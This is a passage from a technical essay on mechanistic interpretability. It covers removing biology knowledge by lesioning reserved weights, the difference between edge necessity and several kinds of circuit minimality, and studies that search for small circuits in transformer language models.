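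They also tested whether the knowledge was really gone by training the models further on biology text. The lesioned model needed 92 million tokens to reach the level of a model that had never had the knowledge removed. The model with the strictest filtering also needed 92 million, and the other filtered model needed 85 million. A model that had learned biology normally and was then trained to disrupt that knowledge needed only 13 million. The lesion had therefore removed far more than a temporary ability to answer, although recovery time can't show that no trace of biology was left.

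### Confined training and specialised components

Selective gradient masking would come close to an exact result if every text were labelled correctly. With plain gradient descent, unwanted text would never change the ordinary weights, and wanted text would train them as if the reserved weights did not exist, so unwanted text could not affect the network that remained after the lesion.

The real experiments do not meet these conditions. Unlabelled text trains the ordinary weights while the reserved ones are active, so what the reserved weights have learned can influence the rest. In the bilingual test, Spanish text also updated the embeddings, which the lesion leaves in place. Shilov and colleagues therefore have to measure the separation on test data, and their evidence is statistical.

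The lesion identity doesn't require an estimate of leakage, because freezing everything outside the component makes the leakage exactly zero. But a change confined to one component can still affect any number of tasks. Suppose a researcher trains one head to close quotes, and accuracy on brackets also rises from 70% to 95%. The identity holds, and would still hold if bracket accuracy had fallen to 55%, even though in both cases the head affects more than quotes.

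A network can have specialised parts without satisfying the identity. The two halves of the digit code separate clearly, but the rest of that network trained alongside them, so zeroing one half doesn't restore any earlier network. The identity holds in Somani's network, but that doesn't show that the program heads specialise in quotes. To test that, a researcher would also have to lesion them on other tasks and compare the damage with that from lesioning random sets of the same number of heads.

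## Why necessary edges do not make a smallest circuit

Claim (d), that a circuit is the smallest one that works, is the hardest of the four to establish. A researcher can test this by deleting the circuit's edges one at a time, but even if every deletion causes errors, removing two edges together might cause none.

Somani defines the test precisely. Let C be a circuit, C − e the same circuit with edge e also zeroed, and D the declared domain. The circuit has the property of edge necessity if

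for every edge e in C, there is an x in D with d(C − e, x) ≠ d(C, x)

Here d is the projected decision, so an edge passes only if deleting it switches the circuit's choice between the two quotes on at least one prompt. Such a prompt is a witness for that edge. An edge passes whether it has one witness or 640. It fails if deleting it never changes a decision, even if the deletion shrinks every margin from 3 logits to 0.1.

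### Four kinds of minimality

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) distinguish four properties that people might mean by "minimal". All four apply only to a faithful circuit, and the researcher has to define "faithful". Here it means that the circuit gives the correct projected decision on every prompt in the domain.

| Kind of minimality | What must be true of a faithful circuit |
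|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one element whose removal makes it unfaithful |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single element makes it unfaithful |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any combination of elements makes it unfaithful |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit anywhere in the network has fewer elements |

As long as the empty circuit fails, each property implies the ones above it in the table.

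Edge necessity corresponds to the second row if the circuit is right on the whole domain. Let P(x) be the correct quote for prompt x, and suppose d(C, x) = P(x) for every x. If deleting e changes the decision on some prompt, the smaller circuit is wrong there and therefore unfaithful. Conversely, if the smaller circuit is unfaithful, it is wrong on some prompt that C gets right, and that prompt is a witness that e is necessary. So for an exactly correct circuit, edge necessity and local minimality are the same property, and neither involves removing two edges at once.

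If a circuit makes mistakes, an edge can count as necessary without helping the circuit do its task. Suppose the circuit is wrong on ten prompts, and one edge causes all ten errors. Deleting that edge corrects the errors, but the edge still counts as necessary because ten decisions changed.

### Three necessary edges where one is enough

Let s be +1 if the opening quote is double and −1 if it is single. Let t be +1 or −1 depending on an irrelevant feature, such as whether the line starts with a space, and suppose that all four combinations of s and t occur in the domain. Three edges add s, 2t and −2t to the double quote's lead over the single quote. The circuit outputs the double quote if the total is positive or zero, and the single quote otherwise.

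| Edges left in place | Total | Wrong when |
|---|---|---|
| s, 2t and −2t | s | never |
| 2t and −2t | 0 | s = −1 |
| s and −2t | s − 2t | t = s |
| s and 2t | s + 2t | t = −s |
| s | s | never |

Deleting any one of the three edges causes errors on some prompts, so all three are necessary and the circuit is locally minimal. But the first edge alone produces the right answer on every prompt. The other two carry nothing useful, and each is needed only to cancel the other. Node 0 in the Space Invaders network was similar, because removing a second connection undid the damage from removing the first.

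Checking every combination of deletions would reveal the two spare edges, but it still might not lead to the smallest circuit. In another network, three edges add s, s + 2t and −2t. The total is 2s, so the network is always right. The last two edges are also enough as a pair, because their total is s. On its own, s + 2t is wrong when t = −s, and −2t is wrong when t = s. With neither edge, the total is always 0. The pair is therefore subset-minimal, but it is not the smallest circuit, because the edge that adds s is enough on its own.

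A search that deletes one edge at a time will never find the single edge s, even though s is enough on its own. Deleting s + 2t leaves a total of s − 2t, which is wrong when t = s. Deleting −2t leaves 2s + 2t. When t = −s, this total is 0, and the circuit wrongly outputs the double quote on single-quote prompts. The search can therefore delete only s, whatever order it tries the edges in, and it stops at the remaining pair.

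Hadad and colleagues illustrate the same problem with six nodes whose outputs combine by exclusive or, which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The inputs are x₁ and x₂, and the nodes compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0. The two x₁ nodes cancel, as do the two x₁ ⊕ x₂ nodes, so the output is x₂. The first three nodes are locally minimal, although the first alone gives the same output. Hadad and colleagues offer the first five as an example of quasi-minimality, but they are locally minimal too, since removing any one of them changes the output. The full set of six is only quasi-minimal, because removing the node that always gives 0 leaves the output unchanged.

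### When adding an edge can do no harm

Local minimality implies subset-minimality if every circuit that contains a faithful circuit is also faithful, a condition Hadad and colleagues call monotonicity.

Suppose C is locally minimal but some smaller part of it, B, is faithful. Pick an edge e in C but not in B. Then C − e contains B, so by monotonicity C − e is faithful. But C is locally minimal, so C − e can't be faithful. So no such B exists, and C is subset-minimal.

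Cancellation violates the condition. In the first example, the circuit containing only the edge s is faithful. Adding 2t makes it unfaithful, and adding −2t as well makes it faithful again. A researcher who starts with all three edges and deletes them one at a time therefore has to pass through an unfaithful circuit to reach the one containing only s.

Even with monotonicity, a subset-minimal circuit may not be the smallest. Suppose a network can close quotes by either of two routes, a chain of two edges or a single direct edge, and neither route interferes with the other. Adding edges to a circuit then never makes it perform worse. The chain is subset-minimal because it stops working if either edge is removed, but the direct edge is a smaller circuit that does the same task.

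A stricter test of faithfulness can guarantee monotonicity. Hadad and colleagues prove that monotonicity holds if the circuit must stay close to the full network across a continuous range of inputs and for every allowed value of the missing components. The allowed values must include everything those components could produce on the same inputs, and any mixture of allowed values must also be allowed. When edges add up, as in the examples above, this works because restoring a missing edge gives it one particular value, and the test already required the smaller circuit to stay close to the full network at that value.

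Under the stricter test, the smallest circuit contains all three edges, s, 2t and −2t, whereas under zero ablation it contains only s. The stricter test lets a missing edge take any value that it has on some prompt, so s can be 1 or −1, and 2t and −2t can each be 2 or −2. A circuit containing only s fails because, when the answer is single, both missing edges could be 2, and −1 + 2 + 2 = 3 gives the double quote. Every other smaller circuit also fails.

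Monotonicity can fail without the requirement about mixtures. If both missing values come from the same other prompt, as they might under resample ablation, they are 2t′ and −2t′ and still cancel. The edge s then passes alone again, but s and 2t together fail.

Strict tests are slow. Hadad and colleagues compared image-classifier circuits checked only on sampled inputs with circuits that a verification program had certified over a continuous range of inputs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, finding a circuit took 0.23 seconds with sampling and about 50 minutes with certification. The sampled circuits averaged 16.5 filters and the certified ones 19.2. But only 46.5% of the sampled circuits were faithful over the whole range, so some were probably smaller because the sampling test was easier to pass.

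### The cost of finding a smaller circuit

A quasi-minimal circuit is quick to find. Adding the network's edges one at a time, in any order, to an empty circuit eventually gives the full network. The empty circuit fails and the full network works, so at some point one more edge must turn a failing circuit into a working one. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point. Hadad and colleagues credit the idea of quasi-minimality and a logarithmic-time search to Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, 2025).

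Finding a locally minimal circuit takes more tests than finding a quasi-minimal one. The usual greedy method starts with the whole network, tries deleting each edge in turn and keeps every deletion that leaves the circuit faithful. An edge that was necessary early in the pass can become removable after later deletions, so the researcher has to repeat the passes until one removes nothing. For a network with n edges, the number of faithfulness tests grows with log n for the quasi-minimal search, with n for one greedy pass and with n² for repeated passes. With 2,000 edges, that means roughly 11, 2,000 and, in the worst case, two million tests.

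Under monotonicity, if deleting an edge makes the circuit fail while many other edges are present, deleting it also makes the circuit fail after some of those others are gone. No edge needs to be tested again, so a single pass ends at a subset-minimal circuit.

Finding the smallest circuit of all is a much harder problem. Suppose a double quote is the correct next token for every prompt in a domain, but it starts 0.5 logits behind. Each edge adds 1 logit to its lead on some prompts and nothing on the rest. A circuit is faithful if, on every prompt, at least one of its edges adds to the lead. Finding the smallest such circuit is the same as choosing the fewest groups that between them include everyone on a list, which is called the set cover problem. It is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case efficiently, and most experts doubt one exists. No edge does harm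 here, so monotonicity doesn't remove the difficulty.

Finding a smallest circuit is hard in general but can be easy in some cases. Hadad and colleagues approach the problem by looking for blocking sets, which are groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. In the network with two routes, deleting the direct edge and either link of the chain stops the behaviour, so there are two blocking sets of two edges each. The direct edge belongs to both sets, so it is the smallest candidate, and it produces the behaviour on its own.

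In a larger network, the search can cover only small blocking sets, and Hadad and colleagues stopped at sets of three. The resulting candidate may be unfaithful, but under monotonicity its size is still a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. In some of their runs, the greedy circuit matched this bound, which proves that no smaller faithful circuit exists.

Testing even one deletion can be hard if the domain is too large to list. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, studies the related question of whether a fixed decision system's answers can still be worked out after one of its inputs is removed. When a compact program defines the system and every combination of yes-or-no inputs is possible, checking one removal is coNP-complete. One counterexample shows that the input is needed, but no known method can efficiently confirm in every case that there are no counterexamples.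 Somani's short, fixed list of prompts avoids this problem.

However, a shorter list of inputs can make more parts look unnecessary. Simas divided each image for a handwritten-digit classifier into 16 blocks and looked for the fewest blocks that determine the classifier's answer. Eleven blocks were enough for the 510 distinct test images, but 15 were needed for every possible combination of block values. In the quote example, if t equalled s on every prompt in the domain, the edge that adds 2t would be a perfect circuit for closing quotes.

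Simas also proves that when every combination of inputs is possible, the individually necessary inputs form the one smallest sufficient set. Simas allows any rule for computing the answer from the remaining inputs, so the rule can always ignore an extra input. The conclusion fails for edges because a circuit has to run with the weights it has and can't ignore an edge that adds 2t.

### The three-edge quote circuit

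Somani's finished circuit for quote closing is a chain:

embedding → MLP 0 → head 7.11 → logits

MLP 0 is the network's first MLP layer. Head 7.11 (head 11 in layer 7) is a program head. An earlier version of the circuit contained a second program head, 9.0. Removing 9.0 changed none of the circuit's decisions, so that version was not locally minimal, and a new search dropped the head.

The three-edge circuit is right on all 1,280 prompts, and each of its edges has exactly 640 witnesses. Cutting any one of them stops information about the opening quote from reaching the logits, so the circuit gives the same answer on every prompt and is wrong on half of them. Any complete break in a circuit for this domain would produce the same number of witnesses, so that number does not measure how strongly each edge contributes.

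For this circuit, the three single deletions are enough to establish subset-minimality, because the edges form a simple chain in which no two can cancel. Three edges have seven smaller subsets, counting the empty one. A subset without the last edge sends nothing to the logits, so it behaves like the circuit with the last edge cut. If a subset has the last edge but not the middle one, the first edge cannot affect the logits, so the subset behaves like the circuit with the middle edge cut. The only remaining subset is the circuit without its first edge. Somani's three deletions therefore cover all seven subsets, and every one of them fails.

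Somani does not claim cardinal minimality, but the circuit is short enough to test for it directly. Somani's largest circuit for a related bracket task has 158 nodes, including all 144 heads. If the other 14 are the 12 MLP layers, the embedding and the logits, then 156 nodes lie between the embedding and the logits. A shorter path would be either the direct edge or a pair of edges through one of those nodes, so there are 157 to test. Running each on the whole domain would take 157 × 1,280 = 200,960 short computations. The 144 paths through a head are the most plausible alternatives, because only heads can carry information from the opening quote to the end of the text.

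A complete test would need to go a little further, because a program head's rule reads the tokens directly and some information might get through without any edge from the embedding. A component with no input can also add a constant that shifts the decision. To rule out both possibilities, the researcher would run every circuit of one or two edges that includes an edge into the logits. If each head has its own incoming edges, about 24,000 of these circuits could behave differently, which is still a manageable number. If all of them failed, the three-edge circuit would be cardinally minimal on this domain under zero ablation.

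Even that would not show that the full network depends on any of the three edges. Edge necessity is defined for a circuit in which everything else is already zeroed. In the full network other routes remain active, and it still closes 1,256 of the 1,280 quotes correctly when both program heads are zeroed. An edge can therefore be necessary in the circuit but have almost no effect on the network's decisions, so claim (d) can't replace claim (b).

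### Searching for a circuit instead of building one

Before building the three-edge circuit by installing and calibrating program heads, Somani searched the GPT-2-sized network for existing sparse circuits for two tasks, one involving quotes and the other choosing between a square and a curly closing bracket. In each round, Somani selected a circuit using one set of prompts and tested it once on a fresh set. Prompts from a finished round could then be used for selection in the next.

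| Round | Prompts for selection | Fresh prompts | Quotes correct | Brackets correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| B | 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| C | 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

The quote circuit in round C had 17 edges and missed one prompt. Its earlier perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because a circuit that is wrong on 1 prompt in 512 would pass a random test of 256 prompts about 61% of the time. Somani's later domain of 1,280 prompts consists of the two sets from round C combined, with no prompts held out.

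The bracket circuit in round C was perfect, but it had 340 edges and used every attention head in the network. Both tasks call for the same algorithm, so Somani attributes the difference in size to how the network distributes the two behaviours rather than to their difficulty.

The result doesn't show that bracket closing needs all 144 heads. After the near misses in the earlier rounds, Somani changed the selection rule for round C to rank circuits first by worst-case margin and then by number of edges. This rule can be expected to choose larger circuits. Zero ablation may also have made the chosen circuit larger, because it can disrupt later layers. Proving that no smaller circuit works would require a different kind of search.

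The 17-edge circuit and the later 3-edge circuit come from different networks, because installing and calibrating the program heads changed what those heads do. The difference in size therefore does not show that 14 of the 17 edges were surplus.

### Testing every subset

In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) also changed the network to get a smaller circuit, then tested the smallest circuits exhaustively. The method repeatedly removes the edges that seem to matter least and trains a small adapter so that the network's output through the remaining edges matches the original output. It keeps a cut only if task accuracy stays within 5 percentage points and the network still predicts other text nearly as well. Senthil Kumar applied it to four tasks in eight language models, with three runs of each, and obtained circuits of 3 to 1,976 edges.

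In 19 of the 96 runs, the circuit had at most 13 edges. A 13-edge circuit has 8,192 subsets, few enough to test them all, whereas the smallest comparable circuit from an unmodified network had 68 edges and about 3 × 10²⁰ subsets. Of the 19 small circuits, 11 had no smaller faithful subset. In seven others, the smallest faithful subset had one to three fewer edges than the circuit. The last circuit had 12 edges, but 3 of them were enough.

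All six induction circuits, which continue a repeated sequence, were subset-minimal, but only two of the seven circuits for indirect object identification were. Senthil Kumar suggests that spare edges remain because accuracy stays almost flat through many cuts and then drops suddenly, so the method stops early when a large cut goes past that point.

These tests covered every subset of each circuit, but not every prompt. Senthil Kumar judged each subset on 200 test examples with a tolerance of 5 points. At an accuracy near 95%, the sampling error with 200 examples is about 1.5 points, so chance could have decided whether a few borderline subsets passed. The tests also didn't cover circuits with edges outside the original one, so they can establish subset-minimality but not cardinal minimality.

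In another experiment in the same paper, Senthil Kumar trained the adapter and the choice of edges together instead of cutting edges in rounds. This produced an acceptable circuit in only 12 of the 32 combinations of task and model, but 5 of those circuits were smaller than the ones from the main method. For indirect object identification in GPT-2, the circuit had 5 edges instead of 58. The two adapters differ, so these are circuits in two different networks, but the 58-edge circuit was clearly not close to the smallest that training could produce.

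In the larger circuits, single deletions instead understated how much the network depended on the edges. Only 12% of the edges in the typical induction circuit lowered accuracy by 5 points or more when removed alone. But removing the whole circuit took accuracy from 100% to 0%, while removing the same number of random edges left it at 96%. A researcher who deleted every edge that fell below the 5-point threshold could easily destroy the circuit.

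The verdicts also depend on the replacement value. In the main experiments, a removed edge carried its value from a partner prompt with a different answer. Senthil Kumar then tried averages on some circuits for completing the documentation of a Python function. A 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-1B was still 92% accurate, but a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-3B and a 64-edge one in Gemma-3-1B scored 0%. A circuit that fails under averages can't be minimal under averages, even if a researcher has checked all its subsets under another rule. In the X-Proportion transformer, the verdict on a single edge also depended on the replacement value.

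### Many circuits for one behaviour

There can also be more than one smallest circuit. If two edges both add s, either is enough alone, and both one-edge circuits are cardinally minimal. A greedy search keeps whichever edge it tries to delete last, so two researchers who list the edges in different orders could each report a correct smallest circuit, with no edges in common.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found something close to this in real language models. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers sorted tokens into four bands by how often they occur in the training data and added a control condition that sampled tokens by frequency. For each of the five conditions, they ran an automatic greedy search three times in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion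 parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

The circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger. But edges that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency band also helped with the others, so the differences between circuits do not establish that the models have separate mechanisms for rare and common words. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also swapped internal values between bands, and the models could use them interchangeably.

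Repeated searches within the same band produced different circuits as well, so part of the variation came from the search itself. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search samples from a set of equally valid circuits. They also cite Méloux and colleagues, who listed every candidate explanation for some toy networks and found that several circuits could meet the usual criteria at once.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from memory. They confirmed by ablation that six of these networks used different components for each rule, and with the same procedure they found that the circuits in those six differed in both structure and function. The negative result for word frequency is therefore informative, although it covers only connections between whole components.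 The procedure could have missed finer differences between positions in the text or between features inside one component.

They also found a flaw in many circuit tests, which keep every outgoing edge from any component in the circuit instead of only the edges that the search selected. In these experiments, the extra edges raised a circuit's accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. A researcher who tests a circuit with the extra edges but reports only the number selected is describing a much smaller circuit than the one tested.
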